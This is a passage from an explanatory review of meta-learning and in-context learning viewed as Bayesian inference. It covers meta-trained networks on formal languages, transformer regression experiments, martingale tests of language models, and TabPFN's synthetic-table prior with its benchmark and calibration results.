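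They also criticize the F-score because it covers only the 25 most probable strings, most of which may have been in the network's training data. For AⁿBⁿ, Well and colleagues instead checked whether the network predicts the end of the string after the right number of Bs, for every n up to 1,000.

| Training strings | Largest n in training | F-score | Largest n with correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
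| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

The network generalises well beyond its training strings, but its count eventually drifts, even with ten thousand times as much data. Yang and Piantadosi's learner found the exact rule, which works for every n.

Long strings are so rare here that the failure adds almost nothing to the average loss. After each pair the string ends with probability 1/3, so only about one string in five million has n above 38. But the network also predicts common strings worse than it should. With 1,000 training strings, its average loss is 0.306 nats per symbol, and the lowest possible is 0.273. The excess adds up to 0.23 nats over a string of average length. By Baxter's formula, the excess would be about 0.0005 nats for a learner that had found the rule and only had to estimate the chance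 of stopping. With 100,000 strings, the network's excess is still 0.16 nats. Meta-training helps it learn a rough version of the language from a few strings, but with plentiful data the network falls far behind exact Bayesian inference.

### Adding and subtracting networks

*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, 2026) looks for the bias in how the weights change during adaptation. In its simplest environment, the languages repeat a pair of numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". Transformers that started from MAML weights reached an average F-score of 1.00 after one gradient step, while those that started from random weights reached only 0.06 after five.

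The researchers then took the adapted weights for the pair (1, 5), added those for (2, 6) and subtracted those for (2, 5). If the weights encode the two numbers separately, the result should be a network for (1, 6). Across 100 such combinations and ten transformers, the resulting networks also had an average F-score of 1.00, without any training on the languages they produced. The method worked much less reliably for networks that started from random or ordinarily pretrained weights.

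These languages differ only in their two numbers, so an initialization that already encodes the alternating pattern would leave only those numbers to learn. In a harder environment, each string has a first number followed by some filler symbols, then a second number followed by more filler. The languages also differ in the two amounts of filler. A network could represent these as the first amount and the second, or as the first amount and the total, and which sums work would depend on which representation it uses.

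Sums based on the first amount and the total worked in all ten transformers, with an average score of 0.98. Of the ten LSTMs, three followed this scheme, five followed the one with the first and second amounts, and two followed none of the schemes that Tenenbaum and McCoy tried. All ten LSTMs had the same architecture and were meta-trained on the same environment, so knowing the environment was not enough to predict how an LSTM would represent its tasks.

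## Transformers trained on regression tasks

MAML learns a new task by changing a network's weights over a chosen number of gradient steps. A transformer can learn a new task with its weights fixed, by reading the task's examples as part of its input. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The standard experiment uses regression. A program makes each training sequence by drawing a random function, such as a linear function with random coefficients, and computing its value at m random inputs, usually with some noise. The transformer reads x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, … and predicts each y from everything before it. Gradient descent improves these predictions over many sequences, and then the weights stay fixed. At test time, the transformer reads a few examples of a new function and predicts the next value. Each function is a task, and the program that draws the functions is the environment.

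### Why training leads to Bayesian prediction

Suppose the transformer has read the examples D of a function f and the next input x, and predicts the value g. Many functions could have produced these examples. Averaged over them, the squared error is

average of (f(x) − g)² = (g − μ)² + v,

where μ and v are the posterior mean and variance of f(x), with the environment as the prior. To see this, write f(x) − g as (f(x) − μ) + (μ − g) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because f(x) − μ does. Since v is the same for every g, the error is smallest when g = μ. This holds for every D and x, so no predictor has a lower average error over all sequences than the posterior mean. Noise in y adds the same amount to every predictor's error.

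If the transformer gives a probability distribution q for the next value and its loss is −log q(y), the average loss given D and x is

H(p) + D(p ‖ q),

where p is the posterior predictive. The divergence is zero only if q = p. Aitchison's theorem states that no forecast beats the posterior predictive on average. The formula adds that every other forecast does worse, so a network that reaches the minimum must output the posterior predictive, whatever it computes internally.

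Training does not require an explicit prior. Suppose a program draws insect species as in the biologist's example, and a network is trained to predict a species' mean length. After the same three specimens, the best prediction is the Bayesian estimate of 13.8 cm, which has an average squared error of 1.16 cm². If the network's prediction differs from this estimate by 0.5 cm, its average squared error rises by 0.25 cm². Unlike MAML, whose equivalent prior changes with the amount of data, a transformer is trained on sequences of every length, so it can learn how far to move its estimate towards the prior mean for each length.

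Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, apply the same argument to other statistical problems. For example, if a network has to identify which of several models produced a dataset, the usual classification loss trains it to output the posterior probability of each model. In logistic regression with small samples, their trained network estimated the parameters more accurately than maximum likelihood, which uses no prior.

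The proof identifies the target of training, but a real network may not reach it because it is too small, has seen too few tasks or has not trained for long enough. If a network treats a whole dataset as one long input, the number of training tasks it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the dataset. Li and Yang avoid this with a network that averages features over the observations. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the number of tasks then needs to grow only polynomially.

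### How close a trained transformer comes

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study environments that mix several types of function, such as linear functions and functions of some other shape. Averaging the formula for squared error over all sequences gives

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the posterior mean, and better training can reduce it. The posterior variance is the same for every network and falls only when the sequence contains more examples.

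Their bound on the gap applies to a simplified transformer. It computes r features of each example, averages them over all the examples with equal weights, and predicts from this average and the new input. An ordinary transformer can give some examples more weight than others. Equal weights are a natural choice here because the order of independent examples carries no information, so the posterior mean doesn't depend on it. With n training sequences of m examples, each from a newly drawn function, the gap is at most about

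r^(−2α/d) + r/(nm) + 1/n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d counts the numbers in one example, including its output, and α, at most 1, measures how smoothly the posterior mean changes with the data. The first term is the error from having only r features. The second is the cost of learning those features, which all nm examples share. The third depends only on the number of tasks.

With the best choice of r, the first two terms become (nm)^(−2α/(d + 2α)). For five inputs, one output and α = 1, this is (nm)^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Longer sequences then help as much as more sequences. The term 1/n is larger only if m exceeds n³, again ignoring constants.

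The posterior variance comes from uncertainty about the type of function and about its coefficients. Uncertainty about the type disappears much faster. Each example multiplies the odds of a wrong type against the true one by a ratio of probabilities. Wakayama and Suzuki assume that this lowers the logarithm of the odds by at least a fixed amount per example on average, and that the drop rarely strays far from its average. The odds then shrink exponentially. If the logarithm falls by one nat per example, ten examples typically turn even odds into about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the true type. The error from uncertain coefficients usually falls only in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of examples.

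The assumption fails if one type contains another. A straight line is a special case of a quadratic curve, so after many points on a line the two types give nearly the same predictions. Each new point then hardly changes the odds, and the odds against the quadratic type grow only like √k. Mistaking the type also adds little error, because the predictions are so similar.

Suppose the training inputs lay around 0 and the new ones lie around 3, while the functions come from the same environment. Exact Bayesian prediction still works, but the network was trained to approximate it only around 0. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the Bayes gap changes by at most a constant times the earth mover's distance between the old and new sequences, with distances raised to the power α. The constant is larger if small changes in the inputs have a large effect on the network's prediction, so they suggest limiting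 that sensitivity. The bound doesn't cover a change in the distribution of functions, in which case the network would also have learned the wrong prior.

### Experiments with a standard transformer

The theory assumes that the inputs and the values of the functions are bounded. Wakayama and Suzuki's experiments break both assumptions, because the inputs and coefficients follow normal distributions. They also use a transformer with ordinary attention. The experiments therefore test whether the predicted pattern extends beyond the theorem. The functions have five inputs and are linear either in the inputs or in the tanh of each input.

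With 128 to 8,192 training sequences, the gap generally fell as the number or length of the sequences increased. A curve that combined nm and 1/n as in the theorem explained 91% of the variation in the gap. Curves that used only n or only m explained 3% and 2% respectively, though they had one fewer adjustable parameter. When the transformer was trained on 12.8 million sequences of 15 examples, the gap was below 0.01. From the third or fourth example on, it did almost as well as a Bayesian learner that knew the type from the start.

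A harder version had three types of function. The table gives the average squared error at the lowest noise level.

| Examples seen | Transformer | Bayes, type unknown | Bayes, type known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

After five examples, the wrong types had an average posterior probability of 0.1%, yet a Bayesian learner that was not told the type still had about eight times the error of one that was. This is probably because the few sequences that still looked like the wrong type caused very large errors. The transformer's error was 43% above the best possible for a learner that is not told the type. With more noise, the errors after five examples were almost equal, at 0.338 for the transformer, 0.317 for the Bayesian learner that was not told the type and 0.314 for the one that was.

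### From memorised tasks to new ones

In those experiments the program drew a new function for every sequence. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew a fixed list of n linear functions and generated every training sequence from a function on that list. Each function has eight coefficients, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each sequence has 16 examples with noise variance σ² = 0.25.

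Two Bayesian predictors serve as yardsticks. The memorising predictor has a prior that gives each of the n listed functions the same probability and all others zero. It predicts with a weighted average of the listed coefficient vectors, in which vector wᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp( −∑ⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / (2σ²) ).

The generalising predictor uses the normal distribution that the list came from. Its posterior mean is ridge regression,

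w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs seen so far and y holds their outputs.

When the training list had up to about 64 functions, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new functions. With longer lists, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. To find out where the change occurs, Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences while keeping the list the same. More training made the predictions less like ridge regression for lists of 16,384 functions or fewer, but more like it for lists of 32,768 or more, even though each function in those longer lists appeared thousands of times in training.

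By the proof above, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss because the training sequences come only from the list, so a transformer that behaves like ridge regression is not Bayes-optimal for its training data. But a new function is almost never on the list, and the memorising predictor gives it a prior probability of zero. However many examples arrive, this predictor settles on the listed function closest to the true one. With 32,768 random vectors in eight dimensions, the closest is typically at a distance of about 1 from a new vector, so the average squared prediction error is about 1. Ridge regression's error is about 0.3 after 15 examples and keeps falling.

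Hierarchical Bayes leads to the same preference. The memorising predictor treats the training tasks as the whole environment, when they are only a sample from it. A learner with a hyperprior over smooth priors would infer from thousands of normally distributed coefficient vectors that the next one will also be normally distributed, and would predict almost exactly like ridge regression. The transformer's behaviour is therefore "non-Bayesian" only with respect to a prior limited to the training tasks.

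The transformer has no such hyperprior built in, so something in the training must favour the smoother solution. The network may store the listed vectors only approximately. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a memorising predictor that replaces each listed vector with a narrow normal distribution around it, and they chose the width that gave the best results on new functions. The transformer still did better. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, and making a small network deeper or wider raised it.

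The threshold also rose only moderately with the number of coefficients, from roughly 16,000 functions for 8 coefficients to 65,000 for 32, although the number of functions needed to cover the space densely grows exponentially. With about a million functions, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at all three numbers of coefficients tested, while the memorising predictor moved further from ridge regression as that number grew.

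### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They model the transformer's forecast as a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts, with weights that depend on the length of the list and the number of training steps S. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

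γ S^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_mem and K_gen measure the complexity of the two predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data that each one needs. The numbers α, β and γ come from fitting the model to the transformer's predictions. (This α has nothing to do with the smoothness in Wakayama and Suzuki's bound.)

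The memorising predictor has to store the list, so its complexity grows with n, while the generalising predictor's complexity stays the same. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the transformer generalises. If the list is short enough, the evidence for the memorising predictor, which fits better, later outweighs its complexity penalty, and the transformer loses its ability to handle new tasks. The evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps. If α were 0.5, doubling the evidence would take four times as many steps.

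They tested the account on linear regression, on a classification task, and on urns filled with balls of several colours, where the transformer predicts the colour of the next ball. For each setting they fitted only three numbers to checkpoints from 11 training runs. In regression, the fitted model explained 97% of the variation in the transformer's predictions. It also matched the finding that wider networks memorise more, by giving them a weaker penalty on complexity. However, a good fit doesn't show that the transformer carries out the model's calculation. The measure of complexity is also crude, since a short program may be hard for a transformer to implement.

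Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about very long lists of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula implies that with enough training, the transformer should memorise a list of any length if memorising still gives a lower loss. In their urn experiments, they saw a slow drift in that direction even with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues saw no such drift when they trained a small network for two million steps, four times as many as usual. Both observations are possible if the time needed to memorise grows faster than the length of the list, as Wurgaft and colleagues predict and found in their experiments. The threshold may then depend partly on how long the transformer is trained.

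The two predictors may cooperate as well as compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies another task that a network can solve from either its weights or its context, and reports that the network's final strategy combined the two. Cooperation between the strategies may explain why pure in-context learning appears at all before it fades.

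### Language models and the martingale test

Large language models also learn from examples in a prompt. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that this is implicit Bayesian inference, in which the model infers what kind of document the prompt comes from. The proof above also applies to text, since the posterior predictive for documents has the lowest possible loss. But nobody knows the distribution of documents. A list of 50 coin tosses is a rare document, and its writer may have invented the tosses, so an ideal predictor of text need not treat them as independent tosses of one coin. The tests below compare language models with a Bayesian learner whose assumptions the researchers chose, whereas in the regression experiments those assumptions came from the environment that the transformer had trained on.

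*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) looks for a property that every Bayesian learner must have if it treats the examples as exchangeable. The learner's forecast must not change on average when it generates further data itself. For example, a learner might give heads a probability of (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), so that after three heads in four tosses its forecast is 2/3. If it generates the fifth toss itself, it produces heads with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 5/7, and otherwise tails, which lowers it to 4/7. The average is still 2/3. Probabilists call such a sequence of forecasts a martingale. If the average drifts, the model's forecast has changed without any new information, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

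They illustrate the danger with a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates the missing results, the company may stop or continue the trial for no good reason.

The six models tested ranged from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. When given 50 coin tosses and asked to generate 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. More of the models failed when they generated 100 tosses. With normally distributed numbers, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with invented patient records written in ordinary language.

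Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian learning on exchangeable data, because a single clear violation is enough. The longer sequences are weaker evidence against approximate Bayesian learning, because a model that errs on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of erring at least once in 100 steps. They acknowledge this problem and rely mainly on short sequences.

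### What the departures cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian learners and ask how much this worsens their forecasts. The additional loss equals the divergence between the Bayesian forecasts and the model's own, as Jeon and colleagues had shown for approximate learners in general. Chlon and colleagues split this loss into the part that remains after averaging the model's forecasts over all orders of the examples and the part that comes from using just one order.

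A model can predict well even if its forecasts depend on the order of the data. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 67% heads, and a model predicts 60% or 74% depending on the order in which it reads the same tosses. The average of its two forecasts equals the Bayesian forecast, and using a single order adds only about 0.01 nats per toss to the expected log loss.

After 256 yes/no observations, the additional loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. Part of this loss may come from a small adjustment that keeps the forecasts away from zero. Both losses are small, but they are several times the roughly 0.003 bits that a Bayesian learner loses at this point because it doesn't know the exact probability. In regression with one input, the 7B model still lost 0.13 bits per predicted digit after 100 examples.

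With 256 observations, copying the observed frequencies gives almost the same forecasts as Bayes' rule, so good forecasts are weak evidence for either method. Small samples distinguish the two better. After four observations of a symbol with four possible values, the models' forecasts, averaged over orderings of the observations, were much closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the observed frequencies, which give unseen values a probability of zero.

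The sensitivity to order comes from how a transformer encodes positions. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses. Without a position encoding, the forecasts were the same for every order, up to rounding error, but they varied slightly with each of four common encodings. Averaging over orders is a remedy when the order has no meaning, and *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) also finds that it makes predictions more consistent with Bayesian behaviour. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples lowered Qwen2.5-7B's loss by only 0.002 nats and did not measurably change its accuracy.

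A low loss on the next observation does not fully resolve the concern about the drug trial. If the divergence is 0.011 bits per invented patient, it adds up to about half a bit over 50 patients, and errors in the same direction can shift the forecast for the whole trial.

### Where the forecasts go wrong

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested favoured heads before seeing a toss. Models without instruction tuning mostly gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different figure. Including actual tosses in the prompt influenced the models much more than stating a probability. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the models' inaccurate initial estimates.

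They also showed the models 50 tosses of a coin that favoured heads, followed by 50 of one that favoured tails. A version of Bayesian updating that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ < 1 at each toss fitted the models' forecasts better than Bayesian updating for a single fixed coin. With γ = 0.9, for example, the evidence never counts for more than ten tosses. Discounting earlier tosses is a mistake if the coin is always the same, but sensible for someone who suspects that it may change. The models may therefore update in a roughly Bayesian way under an assumption that differs from the experimenters'.

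Larger models do not reliably follow Bayes' rule more closely. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters one toss at a time. Their forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but small models often stayed too close to 50% and large ones often became far too confident. Small models also sometimes gave visibly different forecasts when all the tosses arrived in a single prompt.

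In a second test, the models had to identify which of four types of film viewer had given a series of ratings, and then predict that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions of the rating did not reliably improve. A Bayesian learner uses its probabilities for the types to predict the rating by averaging over them, and the models often failed at this step. The Bayesian reference had an advantage because it used the full distribution of ratings for each type, while the models were told only the averages.

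Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions by having a model answer the same question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. The average probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B drifted during roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. The drift was much smaller if the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently, and fine-tuning with a penalty on drift also reduced it. Stable averages are necessary for Bayesian learning but not sufficient, because a model that ignored its earlier answers entirely would also pass the test.

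## TabPFN: an environment of synthetic tables

The transformers in the regression experiments learned narrow environments, such as linear functions with random coefficients. The same kind of training on a much broader environment yields a general prediction method. TabPFN is a transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. The version published in 2025 learned from about 130 million artificial tables and no real ones. On small real tables it usually beats tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees and had been the strongest methods for two decades. No theorem explains this, because the guarantees for such training cover only tables from the program that generated the training data.

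### Writing a prior as a program

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, the "PFN" in TabPFN. Such a network is a transformer trained, as in the regression experiments, on datasets that a program generates. After training, the network is fixed. Given a real dataset, it outputs a probability distribution for each new input in a single pass.

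The posterior predictive again achieves the lowest possible training loss, with the program's distribution as the prior. The designer therefore specifies the bias by writing a program, and the network learns it in training. A prior-data fitted network needs only samples from the program, so the program can be far too complicated for anyone to write a formula for the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Common methods of approximate Bayesian inference need that formula.

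Müller and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian processes. With a fixed kernel, the network's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the exact answer, which is known in that case. They then let the kernel's parameters vary between datasets, which makes the model hierarchical and rules out an exact formula. The network's forecasts were closer to the correct ones than those made using the most probable parameters, and it was more than 200 times faster. It also beat a standard sampling method and was at least 1,000 times faster. These speed comparisons exclude the network's training, which happens only once.

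Only computing time limits the number of training tasks. The learner can model the synthetic environment almost perfectly and still do badly on a real table that the program that generates the training tables would never produce.

### Tables from random causal graphs

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature* in January 2025, describe TabPFN's generator. It uses structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus some noise. For each table, the generator does the following:

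1. It draws general settings, such as the number of rows and columns.
2. It draws a random graph whose arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops. Some graphs consist of separate pieces.
3. It gives each arrow a random function, which can be a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that turns numbers into categories.
4. For each row, it feeds random numbers into the nodes that have no causes and passes them along the arrows, adding noise at each one.
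5. It picks some nodes at random as the columns and another as the target. The remaining nodes stay hidden.
6. It distorts some columns, sorts others into bins and, in some tables, deletes a random share of the values.

These choices amount to assuming that columns in real tables are related because they share causes, some of them hidden, and that a column may be a cause of the target, an effect of it or neither. Columns from parts of the graph not connected to the target are useless for prediction, so the network is trained to ignore them. The prior also favours small graphs. The number of nodes follows a log-uniform distribution, so a graph of 10 to 20 nodes is as likely as one of 20 to 40, provided both ranges lie within the limits.

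Some assumptions behind the synthetic tables are often false for real ones. All rows of a synthetic table follow the same graph and functions, so the new cases always come from the same process as the labelled ones. Whether a value is missing also doesn't depend on the value. In a hospital, though, doctors may order a test only for patients who look ill, so a missing result suggests that the patient looked healthy.

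The developers used real data to choose the generator's settings. They tried many settings, trained a network with each, and kept the settings whose networks performed best on real development datasets, which did not overlap with the test datasets. This is a crude way of learning a prior from related tasks, with the generator's settings as the hyperparameters.

### From a small table to a probability

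Suppose a hospital has records of four patients and wants to know whether a fifth will be readmitted.

| Patient | Age | Smoker | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | no | no |
| 2 | 50 | yes | no |
| 3 | 60 | missing | yes |
| 4 | 70 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 65 | no | ? |

The 2025 version of TabPFN turns categories into numbers and rescales each column by the mean and standard deviation of the labelled rows. The four ages have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 11.2, so the fifth patient's age becomes 0.89. TabPFN replaces the missing entry with 0 and adds a flag that marks it as missing.

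The network then represents each row as vectors. By default, two input columns share one vector, so here each patient has one vector for age and smoking and another for the outcome. Each layer updates the vectors using information from the same row, then from the same column. The fifth patient's outcome vector can therefore incorporate this patient's age and smoking status, then information from the outcome vectors of the other four. New patients' vectors use information from other patients only if those patients are labelled, so the forecast for one new patient does not depend on the other new patients.

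After the last layer, the network gives each class a score. Suppose the scores are 1.2 for readmission and 0 for no readmission. TabPFN divides them by a "temperature" of 0.9 and converts them to probabilities, which gives

e^(1.2/0.9) / (e^(1.2/0.9) + 1) = 79%.

Without the temperature it would be 77%. TabPFN runs the calculation four times, with the columns and class labels in a different order and different preprocessing each time, and averages the results. If the four runs give 79%, 74%, 82% and 77%, the forecast is 78%.

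An exact Bayesian forecast under this prior would not depend on column order or need a temperature. These steps correct for imperfect training, for differences between real and synthetic tables, or for both.

### Accuracy and running time in the *Nature* paper

Hollmann and colleagues trained the network for two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. Each synthetic table had at most 2,048 labelled rows and 160 columns, but they tested the network on real datasets with up to 10,000 rows, 500 columns and 10 classes. They used 29 classification and 28 regression datasets from public benchmarks and randomly split each one ten times into 90% training and 10% test data. For comparison, they tuned the settings of competing methods for up to four hours per dataset.

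The table compares TabPFN with CatBoost, the strongest of the tree ensembles. On each dataset, the best method scores 1 and the worst 0. The classification measure is ROC AUC, which for two classes is the probability that the method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
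| Regression, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN averaged 2.8 seconds for classification and 4.8 seconds for regression, but did better than CatBoost models that had been tuned for four hours. In classification it also beat AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models, by 0.939 to 0.914. In regression, it needed about five minutes of tuning to beat AutoGluon.

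The rescaled scores make differences look larger than they are. If the methods' ROC AUC on a dataset ranges from 0.90 to 0.92, a gap of 0.13 on this scale is a difference of 0.0026 in ROC AUC. TabPFN also predicts more slowly than a trained CatBoost model. With 10,000 labelled rows and 10 columns, one prediction takes 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.0002 for CatBoost. But TabPFN matched default CatBoost with half the training rows, and a good prior should reduce the data needed in this way.

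### Newer versions and harder benchmarks

Several of the authors work at Prior Labs, which now develops TabPFN. The company's report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives the size limits of each version.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (January 2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 (November 2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
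| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

In September 2026, the most accurate variant of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first of 89 entries on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. The standard model took a fifth as long as a recent version of AutoGluon and scored 130 Elo points higher, which means it would win about 68% of comparisons between the two.

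It has many competitors. By mid-November the leaderboard had 109 entries, and a model by the company Neuralk-AI was in fourth place. Its report, *Seldon TFM family* (2026), describes a similar network trained entirely on synthetic tables from Neuralk-AI's own generator, which also leaves some values missing in ways that carry information. The approach therefore does not depend on one generator.

Most benchmarks split each dataset at random, which matches TabPFN's assumption that all rows come from one process. In *Beyond IID* (2026), Lennart Purucker and colleagues also included tables where the new cases come later or from groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. They compared 11 models on 142 datasets. At least one of three pretrained table models, including TabPFN-2.6, was significantly better than every conventional method on half the datasets and about as good as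 the best one on another 20%. Conventional methods clearly won on 42 datasets.

After accounting for the overlap between properties, Purucker and colleagues found that two properties predicted poor results for the pretrained models: more than 100,000 training rows, and new cases from unseen groups. A disadvantage on large tables is unsurprising, since a prior matters less with more data and conventional methods can be tuned on that data. Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, so the benchmark is not independent, but this finding was unfavorable to the company's own model.

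For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs changed the generator to produce more tables with unseen groups, many columns or many categories. The new model ranks first overall on the same benchmark. Tuned conventional neural networks still do best on large tables and on tables that require predictions for unseen groups or later cases, but TabPFN-3.5 matches them on the last two kinds when the table has at most 100,000 rows. For some of the grouped tables, Prior Labs let TabPFN use the group identifier, which the benchmark's standard procedure removes.

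### Why unrealistic tables could be enough

A broad prior can work even if few of its synthetic tables resemble real ones. Suppose one in a million synthetic tables follows the same process as a real table. As with the rare two-headed coins, an exact Bayesian learner's total log loss on that table is then on average at most ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats higher than that of a forecaster that uses the true process. For a table of 1,000 rows, that is at most 0.014 nats per row.

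This argument explains how the approach can work but doesn't show that it does. Nobody has measured how often the generator produces a process like the one behind a given real table. The network is also only an approximate Bayesian learner, and its 130 million training tables would have included only 130 from such a process. Most of the evidence that the approach works therefore comes from experiments.

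Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, trained the same small network separately on each of 11 sources of tasks, using 250,000 tasks per source, and tested it on 16 real classification datasets. Training on the nine synthetic generators gave average ROC AUCs between 0.833 and 0.866. Training on tasks made from real tables, with the original target column, gave only 0.781. Choosing the target column at random, which turns one table into many different problems, raised this to 0.844.

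A generator's resemblance to real data was a poor predictor of performance. Training on one of the generators least similar to the real tables, by summary statistics, gave a score of 0.846, slightly better than training on either set of real tasks. Türkmen and colleagues suggest that the variety of tasks matters more than resemblance, and the effect of random targets supports this.

In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using 40,000 synthetic datasets per generator. Training on tables that each used one kind of function gave a ROC AUC of 0.788 on TabArena. Combining several kinds within a table raised it to 0.834. Adding realistic flaws to the simpler tables, such as outliers and informative missing values, helped almost as much (0.832), but adding them to the combined tables brought no further gain. The researchers attribute this to the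 short training but did not test a longer run.

Such small experiments may not predict the results of full training. Training on the original TabPFN generator gave a score of only 0.576 in this comparison, while versions of the generator reached 0.852 and 0.857 in Türkmen and colleagues' test, which used six times as many training tasks and some different datasets. Bouadi and colleagues also work for a company that is presenting its own generator.

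### Adding real tables

Further training on real tables should improve TabPFN only slightly if its synthetic prior already covers them well. *Real-TabPFN* (Garg, Ali and colleagues, 2025) continued training TabPFN v2 on 71 real tables, with a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values. Like Amit and Meir's penalty, this one keeps the network close to what it learned from earlier tasks. The average rescaled score on the 29 classification datasets from the *Nature* paper rose from 0.954 to 0.976.

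A real training table could be a copy of a test table, which would inflate the score. To avoid this, Garg and colleagues trained only on tables with more than 10,000 rows, since all test tables were smaller, and compared their names, columns and individual rows with those of the test tables. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the synthetic prior had missed something real tables share.

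The choice of tables mattered more than their number. About 97,000 small tables from the web, with around 100 rows each, made the network worse. This and the poor results of training on real tables alone suggest that a moderate number of large, carefully chosen tables can refine a synthetic prior but not replace it.

### Are the probabilities right?

A method can rank patients correctly by risk and still give every patient the wrong probability. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. Exact Bayesian forecasts are calibrated on average over tables drawn from the prior, so poor calibration on real tables would show that the prior fits those tables poorly or that training was imperfect.

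Two results are encouraging about TabPFN's calibration. In *Beyond IID*, adjusting the probabilities afterwards improved most models but made TabPFN-2.6 worse. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applied TabPFN to numerical summaries of images, texts and sounds, which are unlike the tables it was designed for. Across 22,820 tests, TabPFN had the best average rank for calibration, although logistic regression was slightly more accurate.

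In real data, each patient's true risk is unknown. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, therefore simulated patients with known risks and compared TabPFN-3.5 with a version of logistic regression designed for rare events. The analysis was registered in advance. In 44 of 48 scenarios, the two methods' calibration errors were equal within a margin fixed beforehand. TabPFN was better in the other four, which all had 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. A prior should matter most when there is so little data.

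The forecasts performed well on average but were not dependable. At a 3% event rate, TabPFN and logistic regression each gave well-calibrated forecasts in at most half of the samples, even with 3,000 patients. On real clinical data, every method's forecasts were off when the event rate in the new population differed from the rate in the training population. Adjusting the forecasts with data from 500 local patients largely fixed this.

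### Can the designer close the gap?

*TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) reports that TabPFN beats specialised methods on several statistical problems, but warns that the harm from an unsuitable prior may persist however many rows a table has. The learner that assumed all coins were fair had the same problem with a two-headed coin. Success on benchmarks shows that the prior suits those benchmarks, but not that it covers the tables people meet in practice. Outsiders cannot inspect the generator because it is proprietary.

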